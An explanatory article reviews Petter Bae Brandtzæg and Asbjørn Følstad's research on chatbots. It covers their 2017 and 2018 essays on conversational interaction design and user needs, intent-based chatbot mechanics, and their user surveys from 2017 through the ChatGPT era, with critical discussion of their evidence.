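# Petter Bae Brandtzæg and Asbjørn Følstad on how chatbots change interaction design and user needs

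## The authors and the chatbots of 2016 to 2018

Petter Bae Brandtzæg and Asbjørn Følstad are Norwegian researchers who study how people use chatbots, programs that answer questions and carry out requests in everyday language. In 2017 and 2018 they published two essays on chatbots in *Interactions*, an Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) magazine for people who work in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computer systems. In the first essay, they expected that designers would have to design conversations where they had previously designed screens. The second was about users and the needs that lead them to chatbots. Most chatbots in use when the essays appeared worked very differently from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

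In *Chatbots and the New World of HCI*, Følstad and Brandtzæg (2017) defined chatbots as machine agents that give people a natural-language interface to data and services, typically inside a messaging application. In *Chatbots: changing user needs and motivations*, Brandtzæg and Følstad (2018) dropped messaging from the definition and added that the exchange could use text or voice. Some researchers reserve the word for typed conversation and others for small talk, but Brandtzæg and Følstad used it broadly. In *Future directions for chatbot research* (2021), they and thirteen co-authors wrote that the term did not refer to any particular set of technologies. Under this definition, a weather bot with a few dozen stock replies and ChatGPT are both chatbots, so it is fair to test claims from 2017 against today's assistants.

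### The researchers and their project

Brandtzæg worked in media research before he studied chatbots. According to the University of Oslo, he earned a master's degree in psychology from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in 2000 and a doctorate in media and communication studies from Oslo in 2012. Both essays list his affiliation as SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. By August 2026, when he wrote the opinion piece *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, he was professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo and chief scientist at SINTEF Digital.

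Følstad has a doctorate in psychology, also from Oslo. In 2017 he was a senior researcher at SINTEF, and his main interests were human-computer interaction and human-centred design. SINTEF now lists him as the contact person for FAITH, a 2024–2028 project on people's trust in artificial intelligence.

Brandtzæg and Følstad worked together on Human-Chatbot Interaction Design, a project funded by the Research Council of Norway that ran from 2017 to 2022. It brought together SINTEF's specialists in human-centred design and machine-learning researchers at the University of Agder. SINTEF's project page lists Følstad as leader, while the biographical note in the first essay lists Brandtzæg as coordinator. The team worked on two problems. First, people may type or say an enormous range of things to a chatbot, and the software has to interpret them in the context of the conversation. Second, a single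 chatbot serves people of different ages, languages and preferences, so it needs some model of the user to suit more than one group. SINTEF described the project's goal as making natural language the default user interface of the future. Brandtzæg and Følstad were therefore working towards the change they forecast, which is relevant when weighing their forecasts.

### Why interest surged in spring 2016

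Chatbots were already decades old by 2016. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Companies had also long run automated telephone lines and help pages. Apple built the voice assistant Siri into its operating system in 2011, and Amazon began promoting Alexa in 2014.

In early spring 2016 Microsoft presented a vision it called "conversations as a platform", gave developers a framework for building bots and released the first bots on Skype. At about the same time Facebook opened Messenger, its messaging app, to chatbots built by outside developers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared the change he expected chatbots to bring to the arrival of the graphical user interface (menus, buttons and links), the web and the mobile internet. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented chatbots as the solution to having too many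 apps.

Brandtzæg and Følstad gave two reasons for the timing. Artificial intelligence had advanced enough that useful conversation with a machine looked feasible, and people were moving from online social networks to messaging applications such as Messenger, Telegram, Slack, Kik and Viber. The second reason is more commercial. People who message friends all day already know how to use a chatbot and have nothing new to install, and a company that wants their attention has to be present in the applications they use. Domino's Pizza and Taco Bell tried chatbots that took orders or bookings, and Starbucks, British Airways and eBay also set out to reach customers through chatbots. Kik told developers that apps had replaced websites and that bots were now replacing apps.

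Brandtzæg and Følstad cited figures that made the opportunity look large. In 2017 they wrote that more than 1.5 billion people worldwide used mobile messaging apps. In 2018 they reported that Messenger alone had more than 1.2 billion monthly users and over 200,000 chatbots, compared with the tens of thousands of chatbots they had reported a year earlier. They also cited the research firm Gartner's prediction that by 2021 more than half of enterprises would spend more each year on creating bots than on developing traditional mobile apps.

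Messenger's users were mostly writing to one another, the tally of bots covers what developers built, and Gartner's forecast concerns company budgets, so none of these numbers counts people talking to chatbots. Følstad and Brandtzæg judged that the vast majority of Messenger's chatbots were useful or entertaining to a tiny group, "maybe only their developers". They praised some, including Smokey, which warned of poor air quality, and Instalocate, which tracked flights. They rated Google Assistant above everything else on the market because it could handle a follow-up question about the opening hours of a coffee shop it had just found. But they wrote that its conversations still broke down so quickly that it remained an interface for enthusiasts.

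### How an intent-based chatbot handles a message

Those breakdowns result largely from how developers built chatbots for practical tasks. The usual design was the intent-based chatbot, which matches each message to one of a fixed set of purposes, and it long remained the usual design in customer service. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (Clerissi, Micucci and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a service for booking appointments.

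Most of the work comes before anyone sends a message. Developers draw up a list of intents, the goals a user may have, such as making an appointment. For each intent they write example phrases ("Driver license for next monday") and use them to train a language-processing model. They define entities, the kinds of detail the software should pick out, here a service and a date. Finally they attach an action to the intent, either a prepared text or a piece of code that does something in another system. When a message arrives, the software then goes through these steps:

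1. The model assigns the message to the intent it fits best, with a score for how confident the match is, and extracts the entities: "driver license" as the service, "next monday" as the date.
2. The software compares the score with a threshold. If the score is too low, it falls back on a stock reply that asks the user to rephrase.
3. If the score is high enough but a required detail is missing, the chatbot asks for it ("On which date?"). Developers call this slot filling.
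4. With the details complete, the software carries out the action. In the example it replies "Ok, anything else?". When the user says no, that message matches a further intent, whose action creates an event in Google Calendar and confirms the appointment.

*A Comparison of Natural Language Understanding Platforms for Chatbots in Software Engineering* (2020) explains why the threshold in the second step is hard to set. If it is too low, the chatbot answers unclear questions when it should ask for clarification, and if it is too high, the chatbot annoys people by repeatedly asking them to rephrase.

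The software can then make two kinds of error. In a false positive, it picks the wrong intent and gives the user a fluent answer to the wrong question. In a false negative, the right intent is on the list but the software fails to recognise it. Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, name these as the typical causes of breakdown, and note that a comprehensive customer-service chatbot may hold several thousand intents. A longer list covers more requests but also gives the model more similar intents to confuse. No threshold helps with a request that the developers did not foresee. Other messages are hard to match to a single intent however well the developers prepare. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026), a study of mobile voice assistants, has separate categories for utterances that contain several competing intents and for those too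 vague or incomplete to match one.

Følstad, Law and van As also measured how breakdowns affect users' trust and mood. They had 257 people carry out tasks with a prototype banking and insurance chatbot, which failed on the first, second or third task or on none. The more recent the failure, the less people trusted the chatbot overall at the end. Users' mood and their trust in its handling of a particular task recovered once it completed a later task. A single misunderstanding therefore need not drive users away if they stay long enough to see the chatbot succeed.

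A language-model assistant such as ChatGPT composes each reply piece by piece from the conversation so far, instead of choosing from a list of intents. It uses a large language model that its developers have trained on vast quantities of text. It can therefore respond to requests that nobody planned for, and it may use tools such as web search. But the operator loses control over the wording. Staff check an intent-based chatbot's answers in advance, whereas a language model may "hallucinate", producing statements with no basis in its training data, or contradict company policy. In 2021 Følstad, Brandtzæg and their co-authors still described generative chatbots as a research topic. Three years later Følstad, Law and van As found that customer service chatbots were overwhelmingly intent-based, with language models gradually coming into use. Microsoft has since discontinued its bot framework,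 but Clerissi, Micucci and colleagues argued in 2026 that chatbots built on language models still lacked the control that reliable service requires in several domains. The two designs can also work together. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* describes an intent-based system that handles the messages it can match and passes the doubtful ones to a second component, which works out what went wrong.

### Uses and gratifications

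To explain why people would choose a chatbot, Brandtzæg and Følstad turned to uses and gratifications, a theory from media research that they took from a 1973 article by Elihu Katz, Jay Blumler and Michael Gurevitch. The theory starts with the audience, whereas much media research is about what a newspaper or television programme does to its audience. In this theory, people choose a medium because they expect it to satisfy some need, and the satisfaction is the "gratification". For example, a person might open a video app on a dull bus ride for entertainment and a timetable app at the station for information. The essay lists entertainment and information as basic needs, along with social connection and identity.

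According to the theory, people tend to use a chatbot when it seems likely to serve their purpose better than the alternatives. Someone who wants to know whether a parcel has been sent, for example, could instead search a website or telephone the company. Different chatbots may also meet different needs. Brandtzæg and Følstad contrasted bots for quick tasks, such as checking the weather or booking a flight, with Mitsuku and Replika, which people used for company, some of them confiding intimate details of their lives.

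Brandtzæg and Følstad used questionnaires to ask people about their motives for using chatbots. This method is limited because people can only report motives that they recognise and are willing to admit. For example, a lonely person may well write that they were curious about the technology.

The theory is also in tension with the title of the second essay, which refers to *changing* user needs. If lasting needs for information, entertainment and company govern what people choose, a new medium may only serve old needs in a new way. Brandtzæg and Følstad raised this question themselves, and reported that their survey of American users had found needs fairly similar to those in older media studies, "albeit with some interesting differences". The title is accurate only to the extent that those differences are new needs rather than new ways of meeting old ones.

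### The joint publications

Følstad is first author of the 2017 essay, on design, and Brandtzæg of the 2018 essay, on needs. The order fits their backgrounds, but the ideas belong to both men, since they wrote both essays together and the second builds openly on the first. In November 2017 they presented the American survey at the International Conference on Internet Science in *Why People Use Chatbots*, with Brandtzæg as first author. The 2018 essay's account of users' motives comes from that paper.

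The collaboration then widened. *When the Social Becomes Non-Human* (2021), by Brandtzæg, Skjuve and colleagues including Følstad, examined how young people perceive social support from chatbots. Følstad led the research agenda of October 2021, which came out of CONVERSATIONS, a yearly workshop on chatbot research that began in 2017 with about 30 participants and had about 150 registered by 2020. After ChatGPT appeared, the group returned to questionnaires. SINTEF lists two such studies among Brandtzæg's publications, one on early users' experience of ChatGPT and one on why people use it.

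Their most recent joint article moves from why people choose chatbots to how that choice affects their relationships with each other. In *AI Individualism*, Brandtzæg, Skjuve and Følstad (2026) ask what social relationships are in an age of artificial intelligence and look for ways to combine human and AI relationships responsibly. In an opinion piece the same year, Brandtzæg described AI individualism as a shift from networks of people to tailored exchanges with AI agents. In their 2018 essay, Brandtzæg and Følstad had written that they knew little about the long-term effects of relationships with chatbots, including whether they might deepen loneliness or help with it.

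## The argument that conversation changes what designers design

By 2017, the field of human-computer interaction had spent two decades mostly refining web pages and apps. Følstad and Brandtzæg argued that designers would need different skills if people moved their everyday business into messaging threads. They acknowledged that researchers had long studied automated telephone lines, voice control and other systems that respond to ordinary language.

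The argument is conditional, since Følstad and Brandtzæg expected major changes for HCI "if the vision of conversational interfaces holds true". In *Why People Use Chatbots*, published the same year, they wrote that chatbots "potentially represent a new paradigm" and noted that commentators had found adoption weaker than hoped. They were less careful elsewhere. The 2017 essay soon refers to "the future era of chatbots" as if it were coming, and the 2018 essay concludes that chatbots "are changing user behavior as well as user needs".

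Brandtzæg and Følstad predicted that people would switch to chatbots and described what designers would have to do if that happened. The second claim could be right even if the prediction is wrong.

### From layout to conversation

On a web page, the designer decides what people see and where they can go next, so usability depends largely on menus, links and browsing. Følstad and Brandtzæg compared a chat window to a blank canvas. It can show pictures and video, but it hides most of what the service offers, and what happens next depends on what the user types. The designer has to suggest what the user can expect and then make sense of the reply. They called this a move from an explanatory task, showing people what is available and which steps lead to it, to an interpretational one, working out what a person needs and how best to help.

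Suppose a passenger is booked to fly home on Friday but wants to leave on Thursday because her father is going into hospital. On the airline's website, she has to guess that "Manage booking" is the right link. A calendar then shows her all the days with available seats and the price of each, and she notices that Wednesday night is cheaper than Thursday. Links beside the calendar offer extra bags and seat changes. The page gives her nowhere to explain why she is travelling early. If the airline waives its change fee for family emergencies, she will find out only by reading the conditions.

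An airline customer using a 2017 chatbot types that she wants to fly on Thursday instead of Friday. The software matches her message to its "change flight" intent, asks for her booking reference and offers two Thursday departures. She doesn't have to learn a menu, but she won't see a cheaper Wednesday flight unless a developer thought to include it. If she begins by writing that her father is ill, the chatbot probably has no intent that fits her message, even though it contains the most useful fact about her situation.

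On the web page, the passenger can see what the airline offers, but the airline learns little about her. With the chatbot, she can explain what she needs but can't see most of what is on offer. In 2017, the chatbot could also do little with her explanation unless its developers had anticipated it.

Reeves, Porcheron and Fischer (2019), in *This Is Not What We Wanted*, objected in the same magazine that "conversation" was a misleading word for these interactions. They had put Amazon Echo smart speakers in five households for a month each and recorded the minute before and after each use. In one recording, a mother asks for a family quiz, and the Echo replies that it cannot find the answer to her question. She had not asked a question, and the reply doesn't help her work out what to try next. Her family repeats the request with small changes and gets similar replies. In another recording, the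 Echo mishears the name of a music game but asks whether the user wants to hear a station with the garbled name. The daughter says no, and the exchange can move on.

The Echo failed both times, but only the second reply made it obvious what the user could try next. Reeves and colleagues concluded that designers should worry less about rapport and personality and more about what each response lets people do next. This limits the claim about the first shift but doesn't refute it, because the designer is still working on a sequence of words rather than a layout.

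### From single interfaces to whole services

Følstad and Brandtzæg also thought that HCI paid too much attention to the system and too little to the user's goals, which they attributed to the field's roots in software engineering. Chatbots would make this focus on the system harder to maintain. A website's look sets it apart from other sites, but in a messaging app, a person chats with a friend, argues with her mother and books a table for New Year's Eve in the same kind of thread. Companies could no longer distinguish themselves by their interfaces, only by how conveniently people could reach them from the conversation. Designers would therefore have to plan the entire process, across every point of contact between customer and company. Følstad and Brandtzæg suggested learning from service designers, who already worked this way.

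The passenger, for instance, still has business with the airline after it changes her flight date. She needs a new boarding pass, she may have paid for a bag on the old flight, and if the airline cancels the new flight she will want to speak to someone. A website can give each of these its own page, but in a single chat thread she will expect the airline to remember what she has already told it.

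This is sound advice, but it also applies to websites, where customers suffer when a company designs each page separately. How much chatbots add to it depends on how far services merge into one thread, and in 2017 that was still a forecast by companies that owned messaging apps.

### From one user to networks of people and machines

Interaction designers usually design for one person using one device. Følstad and Brandtzæg acknowledged exceptions in game design and in research on computer-supported collaboration, but argued that chatbot designers would have to plan for several people and several machine agents at once. They cited researchers' estimate that automated accounts wrote more than a fifth of the tweets under the main hashtags of the 2016 US presidential election. They also noted that maintenance bots on Wikipedia often redid one another's edits.

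The Echo recordings support this part of the argument better than the first part. At a New Year's party, a guest laughingly tells the Echo that its choice of music is "not what we wanted", as a joke for the other people in the room. But speech recognition is largely designed for people addressing the device one at a time.

In their 2021 agenda, Følstad and colleagues wrote that researchers still typically studied one chatbot with one user, and that the field lacked models of how people and chatbots collaborate. Customer service already used a modest form of such collaboration, in which a chatbot takes the first query and passes it to a human if it cannot help.

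Følstad and Brandtzæg were confident that the opportunities for HCI outnumbered the challenges, and they named four:

- **Digital divides.** Everyday language could help people who are less comfortable with technology. But most chatbots gave everyone the same answers in the same style, which might build in the biases of the people who made them.
- **Conversational breakdown.** HCI researchers had long studied how people recover from errors, and chatbots would always misunderstand some messages.
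- **User data.** People write down what they want, so chat logs reveal intentions that a record of clicks does not.
- **Ethics and privacy.** Conversations with several participants raise new privacy problems, and chatbots might be used to sway opinions.

The last two pull against each other, because a log is most valuable to a designer when people have been frank in it.

### Technology push, Anna and Tay

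By 2018, many chatbots had disappointed people. Brandtzæg and Følstad blamed the difficulty of designing for open-ended conversation and what they called a technology push. Companies were racing to be the first in their sector with a chatbot, often for a poor purpose, and gave little thought to what people would use it for. They give two well-known failures as examples.

Anna was an assistant on Ikea's website that answered customers' questions for more than ten years. According to Brandtzæg and Følstad, Ikea retired Anna in 2016 and explained that people had asked "stupid questions", often about sex, because Anna was too human. Their source, the BBC's *Would you want to talk to a machine?* (2016), gives a different date and a different explanation. Ikea told the BBC that it had removed Anna the year before, and said only that times had changed and technology had developed. The Marketing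 Society also gives 2015. The remark about human likeness came from Magnus Jern, president of the mobile software company DMI, who had helped launch Anna's mobile version and said around half of the questions were about sex. The BBC itself suggested that customer frustration may have played a part. The essay's lesson from Anna therefore rests mostly on one supplier's account. The essay also uses Anna as an example of a product rushed out without regard for users, which doesn't fit well with Ikea keeping it for a decade.

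Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay imitated a 19-year-old girl and learned from the people who wrote to it. Users from 4chan, Reddit and other forums coordinated to feed it hateful material. Tay posted praise of Adolf Hitler, and Microsoft took it down less than 24 hours after releasing it.

Tay does not fit the charge of ignoring users very well either. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Microsoft had run user studies, installed filters and stress-tested the system. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Because Microsoft had studied users but had not prepared for these hostile ones, Tay is better evidence for the 2017 point about networks, which is where Følstad and Brandtzæg first used it. Microsoft's earlier chatbot XiaoIce had some 40 million users in China and did not become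 abusive. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites the journalist Peter Bright's point that XiaoIce operated in a very different environment. The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot isolate a cause because the two chatbots operated in different countries and languages.

Anna and Tay show that a humanlike character can attract questions that have nothing to do with its job, and that strangers can corrupt a chatbot that learns from them in public. But two cases cannot show how common such failures were, or that neglect of users caused them. Brandtzæg and Følstad picked famous failures and did not compare them with similarly built chatbots that companies kept. They also mentioned that users of other chatbots complained of the opposite problem, a "robotic" experience with no personal touch, so Anna's case cannot settle how humanlike a chatbot should be.

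### The gap between expectation and experience

A study that Brandtzæg and Følstad cited only briefly gives their argument stronger support. For *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users of voice assistants, most of them Siri users, between November 2014 and February 2015. Half said they did not know what their assistant could do. Faced with the blank canvas of a conversational interface, some of them felt overwhelmed by the possibilities, and others assumed there were very few.

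Luger and Sellen described the problem with two terms from the design researcher Donald Norman. The "gulf of execution" is the gap between what a person wants to do and what they know how to make the system do, and the "gulf of evaluation" is the gap between what the system is doing and what the person can tell about it. Both gaps were wide with the assistants. People could not tell whether the software learned from them, and those with little technical knowledge tended to blame themselves when it failed.

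Humour made matters worse by making the assistant seem cleverer than it was. All but one of the participants had started by playing with it, for example by asking it for jokes, which drew them in and taught them some of what it could do. But after it had failed between two and six times at an important task, most had made up their minds about it, and they often kept it only for simple jobs such as reminders.

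Participants mainly wanted to use their assistants hands-free, while cycling, driving or looking after children. But all of them wanted to check complex tasks on the screen, and even the two most committed users would not send a message without looking at it first. This is a problem for the idea that conversation will replace the graphical interface, because people relied on the screen to find out whether the conversation had worked.

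The sample was small, mostly British and mostly male, and consisted of volunteers who considered themselves regular users. They also spoke to their assistants, whereas someone who types to a chatbot can see her own words and may have less need for a visual check. But the central finding, that people could not tell what the system was capable of, is directly relevant to the 2017 essay's claim that designers must suggest what a service can do.

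### Free text or buttons

In their 2018 essay, Brandtzæg and Følstad turned these difficulties into questions for designers. They asked how friendly, fast and humanlike a chatbot should be, whether it should be female, male or neither, and whether it should let people ask for a human. They left most of these questions open, but observed that successful chatbots seemed to make clear from the start that they were machines and what they could and could not do.

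A chatbot can offer ready-made answers to tap instead of asking people to type. Brandtzæg and Følstad thought this might prevent misunderstandings and save time, but admitted that it was also "a return to the old-style graphical interface". If the airline's chatbot opens with buttons for changing a date, adding a bag and choosing a seat, the passenger is using the website's menu in a smaller window, and the designer is back to explaining what is on offer.

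In *Understanding the user experience of customer service chatbots* (2022), Haugeland, Følstad and colleagues reported a randomised experiment with 35 participants. They compared free text with buttons, and conversations that explored a topic with conversations that went straight to a goal. Exploring a topic made the chatbot seem more humanlike and more pleasant to use. Free text did not have this effect, which participants attributed to the chatbot's lack of flexibility. If anything, buttons made the chatbot more useful and more pleasant. The result is tentative because the sample was small, but it suggests that letting people use their own words brings little benefit when the chatbot cannot respond to them flexibly.

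### Four kinds of chatbot

By then the Norwegian group had also stopped treating chatbots as a single design problem. In *Different Chatbots for Different Purposes*, Følstad, Skjuve and Brandtzæg (2019) classified them by who drives the dialogue and how long the relationship with the user is meant to last. A user-driven chatbot lets people ask for what they like and tries to respond, while a chatbot-driven one leads them through a script or a small set of choices, often with menus or tiles. A short-term chatbot treats even returning users as new, while a long-term one uses what it has stored about them.

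Combining the answers gives four types, and the paper matches each with a typical purpose:

- **Customer support** is user-driven and usually short-term. The customer describes a problem, the chatbot answers, and the customer confirms the answer or asks again.
- **Personal assistants** are user-driven and long-term. Their designers try to get people out of the dialogue quickly, because the goal, such as switching off a light, usually lies outside it.
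- **Content curation**, such as news, is chatbot-driven and often short-term. The chatbot recommends items and the user accepts or rejects them, since browsing is difficult in a chat window.
- **Coaching** is chatbot-driven and long-term. Woebot, a self-help chatbot for mental health, takes people through a programme of short daily sessions in which much of their input is predefined.

These placements are not fixed. A customer-support chatbot with access to a company's customer records could become long-term, for example.

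Følstad and colleagues then classified 57 chatbots, which they had collected from four blogs and news sites, an award list and their own user survey.

| | User-driven | Chatbot-driven | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 8 (e.g. the bank DNB) | 24 (e.g. CNN) | 32 |
| Long-term | 5 (e.g. Google Assistant) | 20 (e.g. Atlas Fitness) | 25 |
| Total | 13 | 44 | 57 |

More than three-quarters of the chatbots, all of which had attracted some notice, led the user. Følstad and colleagues took this as a sign of immature technology, which made it hard to give people more control. Designing most of these chatbots was therefore much the same work as designing a menu, and the move to interpretation that the 2017 essay described had hardly begun in the products of the time.

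Følstad alone tried out and classified the chatbots, which weakens the count, and he and his colleagues do not claim that the sample is representative. The long-term group is also less impressive than it looks, because many of its chatbots only sent notifications to subscribers. The text puts these at 10 of 16, but the table lists 25 long-term chatbots, so the true share is unclear. Følstad and colleagues expected the balance to change as the technology matured, possibly towards longer relations and chatbots that let the user lead.

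## What users said in questionnaires before and after ChatGPT

Brandtzæg and Følstad's account of users' needs is based on questionnaires. Since 2017, they and their colleagues have mostly asked people who already use chatbots to describe their reasons or experiences in their own words, then sorted the answers into themes. This method is good for discovering reasons that nobody had thought of, but much weaker for measuring how common each reason is, because the counts depend on who answers, how the researchers word the question and how they sort the replies.

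### Why people used chatbots in 2017

For *Why People Use Chatbots*, the survey company Survata recruited Americans aged 16 to 55 in April 2017 through publishers' websites, where visitors could answer a survey to get access to a paid article or video. Of the 301 respondents who said they had used a chatbot, Brandtzæg and Følstad kept 146 and excluded 155 who seemed to be describing ordinary messaging with other people. The 146 had an average age of 30, and 94 were women and 52 were men.

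The key question was "What is your main reason for using chatbots?" Most people answered in a sentence or less. Brandtzæg and Følstad classed 68% of the answers as productivity, which covered speed and convenience as well as help and information. One respondent liked not having to call someone, wait, and then work to get the information out of them. Entertainment was next at 20%, though some of these people only wanted to kill time. Social reasons made up 12%, mostly the experience of talking to the chatbot itself, and curiosity about a new technology made up 10%. The figures overlap because 16% of the answers fitted two or more themes.

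Brandtzæg and Følstad used the same answer to decide whether someone was really a chatbot user and to identify that person's motive. This may have lowered the share of users counted as having social motives, because a vague reply about wanting someone to talk to, unlike one about getting quick answers from a company, could easily look like a description of ordinary messaging.

### Good and bad experiences

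In June 2017 the two researchers collected a second wave of answers, and in 2020 they published an analysis of both waves, covering 207 people. The first wave was the April 2017 survey, so this study is not an independent check on the earlier one, though it used different questions. Everyone described one really good experience with a chatbot. People in the first wave also described a really bad one, while those in the second wave who had ever stopped using a chatbot gave their most important reason.

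The researchers also changed the filter and kept only people who could name or describe the last chatbot they had used. This sample was 38% women, or about 79, compared with 94 in the first analysis. The new filter must therefore have removed at least 15 people whom the researchers had previously counted as chatbot users, so it was evidently hard in 2017 to establish who had used a chatbot.

They sorted the answers using the user-experience researcher Marc Hassenzahl's distinction between pragmatic attributes, which make a system useful for a task and easy to use, and hedonic attributes, which make it pleasant, stimulating or fun. Among the good experiences, 42% had pragmatic attributes, mostly help with a particular task, and 36% had hedonic ones, mostly entertainment. In a further 11%, users praised the chatbot for being sociable or humanlike, which Hassenzahl's scheme does not specifically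 cover.

Pragmatic problems were also the most common bad experiences, at 23%. The chatbot misunderstood people, could not help them or kept repeating itself. Hedonic problems made up 16% and included rude replies, boredom and unwanted contact, such as a text sent while one participant was asleep. In total, 41% had no bad experience to report or had never stopped using a chatbot. The researchers suggested that early adopters may be more forgiving, and that participants may hesitate to criticise the technology under study.

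Older participants were more likely to describe pragmatic attributes and younger ones hedonic attributes. The correlations with age were moderate (0.31 and −0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1). The researchers had not planned this analysis but ran it after noticing how many people recalled talking to chatbots as children. The average age was 27, so the analysis mostly compares younger adults with one another.

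### The first months of ChatGPT

For *Why do people use ChatGPT?*, Skjuve, Brandtzæg and Følstad (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users on 23–25 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They kept 197 of 283 responses after removing 59 people with too little experience, 23 who had mistaken ChatGPT for something else, such as customer service chat, and 4 who had not finished. Of the 197, 83% lived in the United Kingdom, 83% had been to college or university, and most had used ChatGPT 20 times or fewer.

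Productivity again came first, at 55%. People used ChatGPT to find information, write text, and write or fix code. Novelty followed at 51%. Many of these people tried all kinds of requests to see what ChatGPT could do, which makes sense because OpenAI had released it without clear guidance on what to use it for. One participant wanted to learn how AI would affect the job market and how to avoid being replaced by it. Smaller groups used ChatGPT for fun, for creative work such as song lyrics and stories, for learning, or for company and support.

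In *The User Experience of ChatGPT*, Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzæg (2023) had already asked 194 early users about good and poor experiences and sorted the answers by the same pragmatic and hedonic scheme. Users valued useful, detailed information and help with work or school. They also enjoyed being entertained, creating things and being surprised by what ChatGPT could do. The result resembles the one from 2017. This study and the motivation survey may share participants, so it is safer not to count them as independent evidence. Their samples are almost the same size, and Skjuve, Brandtzæg and Følstad cite the earlier paper without saying whether anyone took part in both.

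In the motivation survey, people aged 33 or under mentioned productivity and social support more often than older people did, while older people more often mentioned creative work. This is nearly the reverse of what the 2017 answers would suggest. Neither pattern deserves much weight. Skjuve, Brandtzæg and Følstad reported 18 comparisons by gender, education and age, and three were statistically significant at the usual threshold, where chance alone would produce about one.

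### Comparing 2017 with 2023

The two motivation surveys invite comparison because they share a theory, uses and gratifications, and several themes.

| Motivation | 2017: chatbots (146 people) | 2023: ChatGPT (197 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 100 (68%) | 109 (55%) |
| Entertainment | 29 (20%) | 41 (21%) |
| Social | 18 (12%) | 18 (9%) |
| Novelty | 15 (10%) | 101 (51%) |
| Creative work | no such category | 36 (18%) |
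| Learning | no such category | 34 (17%) |
| Other | 12 (8%) | 15 (8%) |

The same number of people, 18, gave a social reason in each questionnaire, and the percentage fell only because the second sample was larger. The drop is weak evidence that people became less interested in chatbots as company. Even if both groups were random samples, the gap of about 3 percentage points would have a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three.

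The fall in productivity and the rise in novelty as reported motives are too large to dismiss as sampling noise. But they do not show that users' motives changed, because the surveys differed in several other ways.

In the 2017 survey, people were asked only for their main reason. In 2023, they were asked why they used ChatGPT and then for their main reason, with two or three sentences for each answer. People who write more mention more things, including secondary reasons such as curiosity. The table's totals are 174 themes from 146 people in 2017, or 1.2 each, and 354 from 197 people in 2023, or 1.8 each.

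The categories also changed. A student who wanted help with homework would probably have counted under productivity in 2017 but could have counted under learning in 2023. If the researchers had put learning and creative work under productivity in 2023, its share would have been between 55% and 91%, depending on how many people mentioned more than one of the three. That range includes the 2017 figure of 68%, so the two surveys don't show whether productivity became more or less important.

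How novel a chatbot seems to users depends heavily on when they are asked. The 2023 questions were about one famous product, ChatGPT, which nobody outside OpenAI had been using for more than a few weeks, whereas the 2017 questions were about chatbots in general, which about a third of respondents had used for more than two years. A survey of Messenger bots in May 2016 might have found as much curiosity as the 2023 one did.

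The two surveys also recruited different people. The first group was American and mostly female, and took the survey to get past a paywall. The second was mostly British and male, and was paid £1.50. Both consisted largely of early adopters, but *Who uses general-purpose AI?* (Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann, 2026) found that priorities varied widely among 344 early ChatGPT users surveyed in April 2023. The Norwegian group also divided 782 users into three motivational profiles in an April 2026 preprint, which SINTEF now lists as *Who Uses Conversational AI and Why?* If users fall into distinct types, an overall percentage partly reflects how many of each type a survey recruits.

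The order of the motives is somewhat more reliable than the exact figures, since productivity came first in both surveys despite their differences. The nearly identical figures for entertainment may not mean that this motive stayed the same, because differences between the surveys could hide a real change as well as create a false one.

### From motives to AI individualism

More recently, Brandtzæg and his colleagues have asked what part chatbots play in people's social lives. They use the term "AI individualism" for the shift from networks of people to tailored exchanges with AI. The term builds on "networked individualism", the sociologist Barry Wellman's idea that the internet let people draw support from scattered personal networks, with fewer limits of time and place. Brandtzæg told the University of Oslo that AI can also meet "personal, social, and emotional needs", which allows people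 to act more autonomously.

In *Emerging AI individualism*, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025) gave 166 Norwegian high school students a questionnaire with open-ended questions. Most of the students did not regularly use services such as ChatGPT or Snapchat's My AI. Those who did described personalised help, emotional support, entertainment and creative inspiration. Brandtzæg and colleagues saw an emerging shift towards social lives in which AI takes part. The answers show that some teenagers were using AI in this way, but regular users were a minority, and a single survey cannot show a change over time.

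The most detailed evidence comes from people who had customised an AI. In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed American and British users between November 2025 and April 2026. Of the 1,071 people who started the survey, 858 did not qualify. The researchers also removed 16 who had misunderstood what customisation meant and 28 who appeared to have used AI to write their answers, leaving 169.

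Most of them (83%) had customised their AI to make it more useful, for example by getting shorter or more relevant answers. Emotional support or companionship was a motive for 40%. That is far above the 9% who gave social reasons for using ChatGPT in 2023, but the figures measure different things. People who customise an AI are a select group, and the screening question asked whether they had personalised an "AI companion", which may have attracted people who thought of their AI as a companion.

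Even within this group, the share of social answers depends on the question. While 40% mentioned emotional support or companionship as a reason for customising, only 26% described uses that seemed social, such as talking when bored or asking for mental health advice. When explaining what customisation had achieved, 8% said it had given them a place to deal with difficult feelings. No single figure measures social use, because wanting a warmer tone, using the AI for company and feeling better afterwards are different things.

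The answers fit some parts of AI individualism better than others. People enjoyed having something of their own, and about 70% kept adjusting it after the first attempt. The theory describes customisation as something user and AI do together, but 55% had done it entirely by themselves, while 41% had involved the AI, many of them just by asking it to improve their instructions. Some participants did not want a social partner at all, and one made the AI colder to feel more in control.

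Skjuve and colleagues warn that this control may be partly an illusion, which they call pseudo-autonomy. Users choose the tone and personality, but the company that runs the system decides what they can change. One participant tried to stop an AI from agreeing with everything and found it "quite resistant to my instructions".

### New needs or old ones

In 2017, Brandtzæg and Følstad thought that some of the main motives for using chatbots might remain stable because they reflected basic needs such as productivity and social interaction. This was more cautious than the title of their 2018 essay, which referred to changing user needs. The ChatGPT survey fits the earlier view well, since all four main motives from 2017 appeared again.

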